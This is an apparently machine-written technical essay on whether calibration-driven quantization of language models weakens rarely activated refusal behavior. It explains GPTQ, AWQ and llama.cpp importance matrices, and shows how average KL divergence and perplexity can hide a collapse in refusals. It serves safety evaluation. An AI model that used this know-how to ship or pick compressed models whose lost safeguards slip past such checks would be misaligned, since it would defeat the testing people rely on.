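# Does calibration-driven quantization erode rarely activated safety behavior?

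## Quantization, calibration and the argument to be tested

Quantization shrinks a language model by storing its numbers less precisely. A large model consists of billions of numbers, which usually take 16 bits each, and many people who run models on their own machines use copies with 8, 4 or fewer bits per number. These copies need less memory, run faster and often score close to the original on ordinary tests. But a model that declined a dangerous request before quantization will sometimes answer it afterwards.

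One possible explanation is calibration. Many quantization methods run a sample of ordinary text through the model to find out which numbers need precision. Ordinary text rarely calls for a refusal or an admission of ignorance, so the parts of the model behind those behaviors might look unimportant during calibration. Quantization might then damage them without lowering the usual quality scores, which are also based on ordinary text. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on several claims, each of which could be false.

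### Weights, activations and rounding

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. To continue a text, the model converts the tokens so far into lists of numbers and passes these through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers, called activations, by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes on the results. Training fixes the weights, so only the activations change from one text to the next. Finally, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and software uses those probabilities to pick the next token.

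A bit is a single 0 or 1, so 16 bits can distinguish 65,536 values, while 4 bits can distinguish only 16. In *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models*, Rakka, Fournarakis and colleagues (2025) report that going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed for Google's 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 from 54 GB to 14.1 GB.

Reducing weights from 16 bits to 4 means rounding them. Rose (2026), in *Quantization from the ground up*, works through an example that includes the weights −0.89, 0.16, 0.08 and −0.54. The simplest 4-bit scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7 and leaves the sixteenth available value unused. To fit the weights to that range, the program computes a scale factor S, the largest absolute weight divided by 7, which here is 0.89 / 7 ≈ 0.127. It divides each weight by S, rounds to the nearest whole number and stores the result. To use the weight later, it multiplies the stored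 number by S.

| Original weight | Divided by S | Stored integer | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.89 | −7.00 | −7 | −0.890 | 0.000 |
| 0.16 | 1.26 | 1 | 0.127 | −0.033 |
| 0.08 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.127 | +0.047 |
| −0.54 | −4.25 | −4 | −0.509 | +0.031 |

Two weights that differed by a factor of two are now identical. A single large value makes the rounding error much worse. If a weight of 10 shared the same scale factor, S would rise to about 1.43 and three of the four weights above would round to zero. Programs therefore give each small block of weights its own scale factor. A block is usually 32 to 256 weights, according to Rose.

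How much these errors matter depends on the activations the weights are multiplied by. Suppose the four weights feed one output, the sum of each weight times its activation. With activations of 1, 1, 0 and 1, the original weights give −1.270 and the rounded ones −1.271. The errors in the second and fourth weights nearly cancel, and the error in the third has no effect because its activation is zero. If the third activation is 3 instead, the original weights give −1.03 and the rounded ones −0.89, an error of about 14 percent. Someone who had checked only texts that produce the first set of activations would have called the rounding harmless. The worry is that the same thing could happen across a whole model, with rounding errors that have little effect on the texts checked but disrupt safety behavior that those texts rarely activate.

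### Methods with and without calibration

Post-training quantization stores a trained model's weights, and sometimes its activations, in fewer bits without retraining the whole model. The main alternative, quantization-aware training, simulates the rounding during training so the model can adapt to it. Rakka and colleagues describe post-training quantization as the most widely used approach for language models, since retraining billions of weights is often impractical.

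The simplest post-training method, round-to-nearest, moves each weight independently to the closest allowed value, as in the table, and uses no text. More elaborate methods, of which GPTQ and AWQ are the best known, run a sample of text, called calibration data, through the model to estimate which errors matter. (This is unrelated to "calibrated" confidence, the match between how sure a model is and how often it is right.) The sample is small and deliberately generic. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) used 128 random passages of 2,048 tokens each, about 262,000 tokens in total, from C4, a collection of crawled web pages. They stressed that the method used no task-specific data, an advantage for their purpose because such data could have inflated the later test scores.

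A calibrated method is designed to keep a distortion metric small, often the difference between a layer's outputs before and after rounding, measured on the calibration text. The same metric can guide mixed precision, which gives different parts of a model different numbers of bits under a total size limit. The designer estimates each part's sensitivity, meaning how much the distortion metric would rise if that part had fewer bits, and gives more bits to the more sensitive parts. *RAMP* (2026) justifies this by arguing that one bit-width for all layers wastes precision on the robust ones and leaves too little for the sensitive ones.

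### Perplexity and KL divergence

Two scores dominate the testing of quantized models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. For a text of N tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In words: average the logarithms of those probabilities, flip the sign, and undo the logarithm. The result is roughly the number of next tokens the model considers plausible. When Rose prompted Qwen3.5 9B, a mid-sized open model, with "The answer to 2 + 2 is", it gave the token "4" a probability of 92.3 percent, which makes a perplexity of 1.08. After "And then I", the word "was" got 3 percent, and the perplexity for that one prediction was 33.

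KL divergence compares two models instead of a model and a text. Write P for the original model's probabilities for the next token and Q for the quantized model's. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary. In words: for each possible next token, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weight it by the original's probability, and add up. If the original gave two tokens 90 and 10 percent and the quantized model gives them 80 and 20, the divergence is about 0.037. Testers average this over all positions in a text. The usual text, by the convention recorded in llama.cpp's *Perplexity*, the documentation of the testing tool in a popular program for running models locally, is the test portion of WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles.

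On that text, Rose measured a perplexity of 8.19 for Qwen3.5 9B at both 16 and 8 bits, 8.71 with simple 4-bit rounding and 66.1 with a 2-bit format. The mean KL divergence from the 16-bit model was 0.0008 at 8 bits, 0.0675 at 4 bits and 2.14 at 2 bits. Calibration can lower the bit width at which a model collapses. Frantar and colleagues found that quantizing OPT-175B, a large model from Meta, to 3 bits raised its perplexity from 8.34 into the thousands with round-to-nearest, but only to 8.68 with GPTQ. Results like that made calibrated methods popular. These results measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, and Qwen's developers caution in their documentation that the Wikipedia set is a poor test for models tuned to follow instructions.

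### Where refusal comes from

Pretraining, the first and largest round of training, teaches a model only to continue text. The model has no settled habit of refusing, and may continue a request for bomb-making instructions as readily as a request for a recipe. Developers then train it on example conversations, including some in which the assistant refuses a request. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the training process adjusts the main model's weights toward answers that the second model scores highly. If people prefer a refusal to a dangerous answer, the main model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests. Developers can use much the same methods to encourage a model to admit when it doesn't know something.

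All of this is stored in the same weights that produce the rest of the model's behavior. A developer may put a separate filter around a model, but the trained habit of refusing isn't stored in a separate part that a quantization program could identify and leave unchanged. Researchers test the habit by sending harmful requests and measuring the share that the model declines (the refusal rate) or answers (the attack success rate).

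### The argument in five premises

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, come closest to stating the argument in print. They write that standard methods minimize the difference between the original and quantized models' outputs without accounting for the behavior that safety training instilled, so perplexity can stay low while safety degrades. However, they attribute the problem to the quantity being minimized, and they calibrate their own remedy on 128 samples of WikiText-2. The argument that the calibration text is responsible needs more steps.

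1. *Calibration text decides which errors count.* The method works to avoid errors that change the model's outputs on the sample and tolerates the rest. It would count against this premise if replacing the sample with a very different one left the quantized weights, and the pattern of errors, almost unchanged. Round-to-nearest falls outside the premise, having no sample to replace.

2. *That text seldom exercises safety behavior.* Showing that Wikipedia contains few refusals does not establish this. A text with no refusals in it may still run the weights on which refusal depends, if those weights have other jobs as well. Evidence that the machinery of refusal is busy on ordinary text would count against the premise.

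3. *Safety behavior therefore gets less protection.* The test here is the size of the error. If the weights that matter most for refusal took no more damage from calibrated quantization than other weights did, the premise would fail, even with the first two intact.

4. *Safety behavior therefore loses more than other behavior.* More error need not mean more loss, since a behavior with a wide margin can absorb a good deal of noise. The premise would fail if equally rare behaviors with no bearing on safety declined just as much, or if refusal often held steady or rose. Rises do occur: *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can weaken a model's tendency to refuse or unintentionally strengthen it.

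5. *Standard scores do not reveal the loss.* A score that reliably worsened whenever refusal did, across models and methods, would refute this.

The fifth premise does not depend on the other four, and it already has direct support. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and storage format. In nine of them, the quality score stayed within two percentage points of the baseline or improved, while the refusal rate fell by at least ten points. In the most extreme case, a GPTQ version of Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B model, the refusal rate fell by 68 points while BERTScore, which measures how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, rose by 8. The paper's quality scores were all based on written answers, so the finding does not show whether perplexity or KL divergence would have revealed the loss of refusals.

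### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of quantization and safety often conflate the claims that safety falls, that it falls disproportionately, and that calibration is the cause. One result from Wee and colleagues supports only the first. They applied round-to-nearest to Llama 3.1 8B, with weights and activations both at 4 bits. Accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge and judgment, fell from 62.6 to 37.5 percent, while average accuracy on eleven general tasks fell from 68.0 to 34.9 percent. General accuracy fell by more points, so there is no sign of a disproportionate safety loss, and calibration text cannot have caused the decline because round-to-nearest uses none.

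Safety loss is disproportionate if safety behavior degrades more than comparable behavior at the same compression. Deciding which behavior is comparable is hard. Kadadekar's Llama 3.2 result looks disproportionate, but it compares refusal with a similarity score. A refusal is close to a yes-or-no outcome, so a small internal shift can flip it, whereas a similarity score changes gradually. A fairer test would compare refusal with another all-or-nothing trained behavior, such as obeying an instruction to answer in a fixed format.

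It is even harder to establish that calibration causes the loss of refusal. In Kadadekar's data, seven of the eleven GPTQ and AWQ versions combined stable quality with a large loss of refusal, and none of the six Q4_K_M versions did. Q4_K_M is a roughly 4-bit format that llama.cpp can produce without calibration text, but the formats also differ in how they group weights, how they round and how many bits they use on average. Any of these differences could explain the result. A clean test would hold the model, the method and the bit-width fixed and change only the calibration text.

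The remedy depends on the cause. If the calibration text is the problem, adding harmful requests and refusals to the sample should help, and doing so takes almost no extra work. If quantization is damaging the whole model, the remedy is to use more bits. If refusal is fragile for some other reason, a better sample may not help much.

With open-weight models, which anyone can download, someone other than the developer often chooses among these remedies. The developer can test refusal on the version it releases, but another person may pick the format and calibration text later. Qwen's documentation explains how users can quantize the models themselves and, where the team has not published a version because it did not work, suggests looking for one made by others. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 4 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, to quantized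 derivatives. That figure excludes models that people quantize themselves after downloading the full weights. Kadadekar describes post-training quantization as part of the default way to run models locally, and warns that people often check the result for quality first and for safety later, if at all.

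## How calibration text decides which weights are protected

Calibration text influences most quantized models through a table of averages for each layer. The best-known methods minimize a formula that uses this table to determine how much each weight error counts, so we can calculate how well a strong but rare signal would be preserved. The formula protects common signals more, sometimes much more. However, several popular methods can't apply it precisely enough to single out a rare signal, and others don't use it at all.

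### The layer objective

Most calibrated methods quantize one layer at a time. A layer's weights form a matrix W, with a column for each incoming activation and a row for each output. For each token, the layer receives a list of activations x and computes Wx. Quantization replaces W with nearby weights W + ΔW, which adds an error of ΔWx to the layer's output for that token.

Frantar and colleagues choose the quantized weights that minimize the squared output error over the calibration tokens. The squared length of any list of numbers v equals tr(vvᵀ), where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a square table. Setting v = ΔWx gives

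$$\lVert \Delta W x\rVert^2=\operatorname{tr}(\Delta W\,x x^{\top}\Delta W^{\top})$$

The weight error is the same for every token, so averaging over N calibration tokens affects only the middle term:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \Delta W x_i\rVert^2=\operatorname{tr}(\Delta W\,H\,\Delta W^{\top}),\qquad H=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i x_i^{\top}$$

The text enters this formula only through H. Each diagonal entry of H is the mean square of one input channel, meaning the average of its squared activations. Each off-diagonal entry records how far two channels rise and fall together. Two texts that produced the same H would lead to the same quantized layer, whatever they were about. (Frantar and colleagues' H is twice the sum instead of the average, but a constant factor doesn't change which weights are best.)

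A model often represents a property of the text as a direction, which is a particular combination of channels. For a direction u of length 1, the mean square of the activations along it is uᵀHu, and a weight error of size ε along u adds ε²uᵀHu to the mean squared output error. The mean square is the frequency of a signal times the square of its strength, so a weight error along a strong but rare signal can add less than an equal error along a weak signal that is always present.

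### GPTQ and error compensation

GPTQ works through a layer column by column. It rounds the weights in one column, then adjusts the columns it hasn't yet rounded to cancel as much of the resulting output error as possible. If w is the weight it has just rounded, in column q, the adjustment to the other weights in that row is

$$\delta=-\frac{w-\operatorname{quant}(w)}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,(H^{-1})_{:,q}$$

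where quant(w) is the rounded value and H⁻¹ is the inverse of H, restricted to the columns still in play. The size of each adjustment depends on how closely the channels moved together in the calibration text.

Suppose two channels each have a mean square of 1 in the calibration text and an average product of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. If rounding raises the first weight by 0.05, GPTQ compensates by lowering the second by 0.04. When both activations equal 1, the errors nearly cancel, and compensation cuts the output error from 0.05 to 0.01. But on text with a less common pattern, where the first activation is 1 and the second is −1, the errors add up and compensation raises the output error from 0.05 to 0.09. These figures leave out the later rounding of the second weight.

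GPTQ not only neglects uncommon patterns but can move error onto them, so a model quantized this way can be worse than a plainly rounded one on text unlike the sample. This is the most direct support for the idea that calibration could harm rarely used behavior. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) identifies GPTQ with Babai's nearest-plane algorithm, an established way to find a grid point close to a target. In this geometric picture, H stretches the space so that distances along frequently used directions count for more.

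GPTQ has one built-in restraint. To avoid numerical trouble when inverting H, Frantar and colleagues add a small constant λ to every diagonal entry, which they set at 1 percent of the average diagonal value. This damping changes the cost to

$$\operatorname{tr}(\Delta W(H+\lambda I)\Delta W^{\top})=\operatorname{tr}(\Delta W H\Delta W^{\top})+\lambda\lVert\Delta W\rVert^2$$

The added term penalizes every weight error, even along a direction that the calibration text never used. If λ is very large, that term dominates, and the best choice for each weight is the closest allowed value. Increasing the damping therefore moves the method from full reliance on the calibration text toward round-to-nearest.

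### AWQ and the importance matrix

*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) found that the size of a channel's activations was a much better guide to whether it needed protection than the size of its weights. Rounding Meta's OPT-6.7B to 3 bits raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping the 1 percent of channels with the largest activations at 16 bits lowered it to 11.39. Keeping the 1 percent with the largest weights lowered it only to 22.37, and keeping a random 1 percent gave 24.23.

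Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit channels is awkward for hardware, so AWQ protects channels by scaling them. It multiplies a channel's weights by a factor s greater than 1 and divides its activations by s, which leaves the layer's output unchanged before rounding. A block's rounding step depends on its largest weight, so enlarging a smaller weight usually doesn't change the step. The rounding error then stays about the same size but is multiplied by a smaller activation, so the channel's output error falls by roughly a factor of s.

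Protecting some weights can increase the rounding error of others. Doubling the weights in the most active 1 percent of channels brought OPT-6.7B's perplexity down to 11.92, but multiplying them by 4 gave 12.36. At that factor, the enlarged weights changed the rounding step in 21 percent of the blocks, which made rounding coarser for the other weights in those blocks. To balance the two effects, AWQ sets each channel's factor to the channel's average absolute activation raised to a power α. It tries 20 values of α between 0 and 1 and keeps the one with the smallest layer output error on the calibration text.

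Fitting a single number per layer leaves little room to overfit. Lin and colleagues tested this, again with OPT-6.7B at 3 bits, by calibrating on one kind of text and measuring perplexity on another. They used abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, and emails from the energy company Enron.

| Method | Calibration text | Perplexity on PubMed | Perplexity on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
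| GPTQ | PubMed | 32.48 | 50.41 |
| GPTQ | Enron | 34.81 | 45.52 |
| AWQ | PubMed | 32.56 | 45.07 |
| AWQ | Enron | 33.16 | 44.57 |

Calibrating on the wrong text raised GPTQ's perplexity by 2.3 points on the abstracts and 4.9 on the emails, and AWQ's by 0.6 and 0.5. The choice of text therefore changes where the errors fall, and much more so for GPTQ, which relies on correlations between channels. However, the test used an old model at a low bit-width, and both texts were ordinary prose, so it doesn't show what happens to a behavior that neither text calls for.

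In llama.cpp, calibration takes the form of an importance matrix. The tool that computes it runs a text file of the user's choice through the model and sums the squared activations of each channel, which amounts to keeping only the diagonal of H. The quantizer can then give more weight to errors in channels with larger activations. As a sample file, llama.cpp's documentation suggests the training portion of the same Wikipedia dataset whose test portion is used to measure perplexity. *quantize*, the documentation for the quantization tool, recommends using a suitable importance matrix to limit accuracy loss.

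Chat models use special tokens to mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. By default, the importance-matrix tool treats these tokens as ordinary characters, and parsing them correctly requires turning on an option. This default matters for safety because calibrating on saved conversations without the option may produce activations that differ from those in a real chat, where refusals happen.

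### Choosing bit-widths under a size budget

Mixed precision uses the same kind of estimate for a larger decision. Suppose part m of a model has nₘ weights, and storing it at b bits would do an estimated damage cₘ(b). The designer chooses a bit-width bₘ for each part to

$$\text{minimize}\ \sum_m c_m(b_m)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_m n_m b_m\le B\sum_m n_m$$

where B is the average number of bits the budget allows. Yoshida and Ichikawa (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Sensitivity*, treat this as a knapsack problem, the classic puzzle of packing the most value into limited space. An extra bit typically cuts the squared rounding error by a factor of about 4, an approximation that *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) also gives for llama.cpp's formats. Under that assumption, Yoshida and Ichikawa prove that the ideal allocation gives a part one more bit for every fourfold increase in its sensitivity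 per weight. If calibration underestimated a part's importance by a factor of 16, the part would end up two bits short.

Recent methods estimate the damage in different ways, and the simplest measure is output error. Harma, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) rank columns by the diagonal of H in *MXSens*, a method for a hardware format that stores numbers in blocks of 32. They give the top 32 columns in each layer 8 bits and the rest 6 or 4. To decide how many columns in a layer get 6 bits, they quantize that layer alone and measure the change in the model's final output.

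Fisher information measures how strongly small changes to the weights alter the model's predictions. Programs usually estimate it from squared gradients, the rates at which the prediction error changes as each weight changes. *FAMPWQ* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds the rounding error of one layer at a time and records how much that layer's Fisher information shifts. It finds that sensitivity differs by orders of magnitude between layers of the same model. Llama 3 8B has 224 layers, and choosing one of three bit-widths for each gives about 10¹⁰⁶ possible allocations, so *FAMPWQ* trains a small reinforcement-learning program to search for a good one.

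Other methods use perplexity or its logarithm, the average prediction loss. *ScaleBITS* (Li, Chou and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much the loss on calibration text would change with the precision of each small block of weights. Yoshida and Ichikawa start from their knapsack solution, then try moving bits between parts and keep a swap only if the calibration loss falls. In llama.cpp, the contributor EAddario (2025) proposed a routine to pick a bit-width for each weight table to reach a chosen file size, using errors weighted by the importance matrix.

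For a small weight change Δθ, the average KL divergence from the original model is about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the Fisher information. Methods that target this divergence must account for how later layers transform an error, which used to be slow. *GPTQ-2D* (Chen, Hoefler and Alistarh, 2026) extends GPTQ's compensation to the output side of each layer, and cuts the time to quantize a 70-billion-weight Llama model this way from 8.6 days to 1.6 hours on one graphics card.

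Measures based on the model's predictions could neglect safety weights that measures based on layer output error would protect. Li and colleagues show that their sensitivity for a single weight is the product of the sizes of the incoming activation, the gradient at the output, and the rounding error. Suppose the activation along some direction tracks how harmful any text is, but affects the next token only when someone makes a harmful request. On Wikipedia articles, the direction would be active, so a method that preserves layer outputs would protect it, but its gradient would be close to zero, so a method that preserves predictions would not. A distortion metric closer to the model's final behavior can therefore be a worse measure of damage to behavior that the calibration text doesn't elicit.

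*ScaleBITS* rounds each weight to the nearest allowed value, but it uses calibration text to set how many values are allowed. A method labeled "round-to-nearest" can therefore still depend on calibration text.

### A rare direction, worked through

Suppose a layer has an ordinary direction whose activations have a mean square of 1, and a safety direction whose activation is 10 on 1 token in 10,000 and 0 on the rest. The mean square along the safety direction is 10² / 10,000 = 0.01. Judged by mean square on the calibration text, the safety direction looks a hundred times less important than the ordinary one, although it is ten times as strong when active.

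A weight error of size ε adds ε² to the average loss along the ordinary direction but only 0.01ε² along the safety direction, so the weight error along the safety direction can be ten times as large for the same loss. When the safety direction activates, its strength of 10 multiplies that error again, so the output error is 100 times the typical error along the ordinary direction. In general, a signal that appears on a fraction p of tokens can have an output error 1/√p times as large for the same average loss. The signal's strength cancels out because a stronger signal increases the protection of its weights but also magnifies the remaining error.

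The factor of 100 exaggerates the harm in one respect, because the safety signal is also ten times as strong as the ordinary one. If the ordinary signal is off by 2 percent, the safety signal is off by 20 percent. Under round-to-nearest, whose errors are about the same size in every direction, both would be off by the same percentage.

Damping narrows the relative gap. If the average diagonal entry of H is 1, GPTQ's usual setting gives λ = 0.01. The ordinary direction then has an effective mean square of 1.01 and the safety direction 0.02. Real models have a few channels with very large activations, which raise the average and therefore λ. An average of 10 would give λ = 0.1.

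| Damping λ | Weight error for equal cost, relative to the ordinary direction | Output error when the safety direction activates, relative to the ordinary direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 7.1 | 71 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 32 |

The problem can arise even when the sample includes the event. GPTQ's original sample of 262,144 tokens would contain about 26 tokens on which the safety direction activates. If those tokens occurred independently, the chance of seeing none would be about 4 in a trillion. A larger sample of the same text would measure the mean square more accurately, but it would still come out at 0.01, and raising it would require a different mix of text.

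A calibration sample is likely to contain no examples of the event if it is rarer or comes in clusters. At 1 token in a million, 77 percent of samples would contain none. Refusals are clustered, since each is a run of related tokens. If the event made up 1 in 10,000 tokens but came in runs of 50, the sample would contain half a run on average, and about 59 percent of samples would contain none. In those cases the calibration text would assign no value to the safety direction, and only damping would protect it.

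These figures describe what the formula permits, but an actual quantizer may not use all of that freedom. GPTQ can choose only among a few values for each weight and compensate only by changing weights it hasn't yet rounded. Still, some directions usually matter far less than others on calibration text, which leaves the quantizer plenty to exploit. Yoshida and Ichikawa calculate, for each weight table, how badly a single sensitivity score can misjudge an error depending on the error's direction. The worst-case factor ranges from 10 to 10¹³ across typical tables. These calculations don't show whether refusal depends on any of the directions that matter less.

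### What safety shares with everything else

The example assumes that the quantizer can treat the safety direction differently from the ordinary one. GPTQ can do this to some degree because it uses the off-diagonal entries of H. AWQ and the importance matrix work with whole channels, so they can't separate two directions that use the same channels.

Suppose the safety direction is spread evenly over 4,096 channels. When it activates at strength 10, it adds about 0.024 to each channel's squared activation. Averaged over all tokens, this is about 0.000002. Each channel's importance therefore comes almost entirely from other activity, and every direction that uses the same channels gets the same protection. A method that protects channels could leave safety behavior unprotected only if that behavior depended mainly on channels with low activation on ordinary text.

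Bit allocation is often coarser still. *FAMPWQ* gives a whole layer one bit-width. *ScaleBITS* works with blocks that may hold 64 × 64 weights, after reordering the rows and columns to bring sensitive weights together. The weights in such a block contribute to many behaviors, and a block that ordinary text marks as sensitive keeps its bits for all of them. Safety loses from this only if it depends more than other behavior does on the blocks that ordinary text ranks low. (A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, may have rarely used experts for which that is more plausible.)

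Some quantization methods, such as round-to-nearest, use no calibration text, so it cannot skew which weights they protect. *ReRound* (2026) uses only the weights to decide whether to round up or down when the choice is close. Other methods apply a fixed rotation before rounding, which mixes the channels so that no single large value dominates a block's scale factor. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) surveys these methods and also examines what developers release. It found that the leading mixture-of-experts models released with 4-bit weights in 2025 and 2026 relied on block scale factors, extra precision for sensitive parts and, in some cases, quantization-aware training. Some developers' own releases do use AWQ, which relies on calibration text, so the calibration argument applies to some of the models people download but not all.

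### Does the choice of text matter in practice?

Williams and Aletras (2023) compared several calibration sets and concluded that the choice affects how well compression works. Paglieri and colleagues disputed this in *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs* (2024). They pointed out that most of the reported differences were within two standard deviations, so chance could account for them. They also argued that much of what the field believed was based on OPT-6.7B, an older model with unusually troublesome outliers. Newer models were less sensitive to the calibration set, and Command-R, a 35-billion-weight model, tolerated simple quantization well.

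*DuQuant* (2024) also found that changing the calibration dataset had a minor effect in tests on Llama 2 7B, which included calibrating on random tokens. The paper attributes outliers in recent models mostly to model structure and much less to the text. Lin and colleagues' PubMed and Enron test used OPT-6.7B, so a newer model might show a smaller effect.

These studies covered the models and methods of 2024 and mostly measured general quality. They weaken the claim that calibration text has much effect on average quality, but they can't rule out an effect on a rare behavior, because a large change on 1 token in 10,000 would barely affect the average.

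Later work suggests that an average can hide uneven losses. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) tested 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ versions of Llama 3.1 8B at default settings. Both kept over 99 percent of the original model's score on knowledge tests. On reasoning, GPTQ kept 81 percent and AWQ kept 87 percent. On instruction following, GPTQ kept 89 percent and AWQ lost nothing. These results fit the idea that GPTQ does more damage than AWQ to behavior unlike its calibration text, but on Qwen 2.5 7B, GPTQ kept 99 percent of the reasoning score and AWQ kept 95 percent. In the same study, calibrating on task-specific text improved reasoning by up to 50 percent in pruned models, which have had weights deleted. The choice of text can evidently matter a good deal when compression is severe, though pruning removes much more than 4-bit rounding does.

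Researchers have also tried to make calibration less dependent on the sample. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models*, add a penalty λ‖ΔW‖² to the layer objective, the same form that damping takes. Their reasoning is that a quantizer can reach a low error on the sample by moving the weights a long way from their original values. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

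$$\lvert\text{true error}-\text{calibration error}\rvert\le R^2M^2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where R is the largest allowed distance from the original weights, M is the largest input size, K is the number of quantized versions within that distance, and n is the number of calibration inputs. Keeping the weights closer to the original tightens the guarantee. In a test on Llama 2 7B at 4 bits, accuracy over eight tasks peaked at a moderate penalty, with worse results at either extreme.

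The theorem assumes that the calibration inputs come from the same source as later inputs, so it covers error from too small a sample but not from the wrong kind of text. For any input, however, the output error can't exceed the size of the weight error times the size of the input. Limiting the distance from the original weights therefore limits the output error even on a harmful request that resembles nothing in the sample. Zhao and colleagues measured perplexity and general accuracy, so their results don't show whether the penalty preserves refusals.

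### The prediction for refusal

Round-to-nearest and GPTQ distribute error differently even when they quantize the same model with the same bit-width, block size and allowed values. Round-to-nearest leaves errors of similar size in every direction. GPTQ reduces the average output error on its calibration sample by moving weight error from the directions the sample uses heavily into those it rarely uses. If refusal depends mainly on those rarely used directions, the GPTQ copy should have better perplexity but a lower refusal rate than the round-to-nearest copy.

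If this argument is right, AWQ and the importance matrix should do less harm than GPTQ, because they can't separate directions that share the same channels. Raising GPTQ's damping, with everything else fixed, should also restore refusals as the quantized weights approach those from round-to-nearest.

The comparison makes sense only where both quantized copies still work. At 3 bits, round-to-nearest broke OPT-175B, and a model that can't produce coherent text can't refuse a request coherently. GPTQ would look safer there only because it kept the model working. At 4 bits, the two methods are close enough to compare. Lin and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 5.47 at 16 bits, which rose at 4 bits to 5.73 with round-to-nearest in blocks of 128 weights, 5.69 with GPTQ and 5.60 with AWQ.

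Even at 4 bits, calibration could help refusal overall. A model must process a request's wording before it can refuse, and that processing depends on the common directions that calibration protects. Greater accuracy along those directions might outweigh the added error along rare ones. The prediction that calibration weakens refusal holds only if refusal depends on rare directions strongly enough for the added error to outweigh that benefit. If carefully matched GPTQ copies refused at least as often as round-to-nearest copies, calibration on ordinary text would not explain the loss of refusals, even though the layer objective favors common signals.

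## What perplexity and average KL divergence can miss

If quantization does weaken refusal, someone could still catch the loss before releasing the model. At that stage the weights are final, and testers use perplexity and average KL divergence only to decide whether to accept them. If these metrics miss the loss, the damaged model can pass, whatever caused the damage.

### The dilution of a rare failure

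Suppose a test text has 100,000 tokens, and 20 of them are the opening word of a refusal. The quantized model's KL divergence from the original is 5 on those 20 tokens and 0.01 on all the others. (The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms.) A divergence of 5 is very large. If the original model gave the opening word a probability of 99 percent, the quantized model gives it about 0.6 percent. Assume the rest has gone to words that begin an answer. The average is then

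$$\frac{20\times 5+99{,}980\times 0.01}{100{,}000}\approx 0.011$$

Without the damage, the average KL divergence would have been 0.010. The damage raised it by a tenth, although the model has almost stopped refusing. By comparison, Rose's figures for Qwen3.5 9B differed by a factor of more than 80 between 8 bits and 4.

Software error can hide a change that small. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) tested PyTorch's standard KL function on two 8-bit models that were nearly identical to their originals. At the models' own precision, the function understated the average KL divergence by 19.0 percent for one model and 4.4 percent for the other.

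Perplexity changes even less. If the probability of the correct word falls by a factor of about 150 on the same 20 tokens, the average log loss rises by 0.001, which raises perplexity from 8.19 to 8.20.

To compute these scores, testers give both models the test text's own earlier words at every position, not the words each model would have chosen. This also limits the measured damage to a few tokens. Once the text contains "I can't help", even a model that would never have started that sentence may continue it correctly, whereas in real use it would have written the dangerous answer.

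### Tail scores and separate prompts

Whether a model passes depends on how the tester summarizes these 100,000 numbers. Suppose the tester rejects a model if the damage more than doubles its score.

| Score | Without the damage | With the damage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.010 | 0.011 | Accept |
| 99th percentile | 0.010 | 0.010 | Accept |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.010 | 0.010 | Accept |
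| Average of the worst 1 percent of tokens | 0.010 | 0.110 | Reject |
| Maximum | 0.010 | 5 | Reject |
| Average over the 20 refusal openings | 0.010 | 5 | Reject |

The percentiles miss the damage because only 0.02 percent of the tokens are damaged. A thousand tokens lie above the 99th percentile, so 20 damaged ones don't change it. This matters in practice because llama.cpp's testing tool includes the 90th and 99th percentiles in its output (*fix KLD percentile output*).

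The maximum KL divergence does catch the damage, but a tester who rejected every model with a high maximum would also reject many harmless ones. According to Modular's documentation on checking a model after moving it to new software, a high maximum with a low average points to one position that diverges badly. In real text, that position might be an unusual surname or a misprint.

A separate set of harmful requests avoids both problems, because the tester knows what each prompt is meant to test. Averaging can still dilute the result. If only the first token of a 50-token refusal has diverged, the average over the whole refusal is 0.11, even though the divergence at that token is 5. It is simpler to let both models answer and count the refusals.

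The general scores don't measure failures on prompts that the text doesn't contain. If the 100,000 tokens come from Wikipedia and include no harmful requests, every score in the first five rows is 0.010 whether or not the model still refuses. The choice of text also affects scores for ordinary behavior. localbench's *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark* reports that the common Q4_K_M format usually scores between 0.01 and 0.03 on Wikipedia passages and does worse on realistic inputs of up to 30,000 tokens.

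### Why KL divergence is stricter than perplexity

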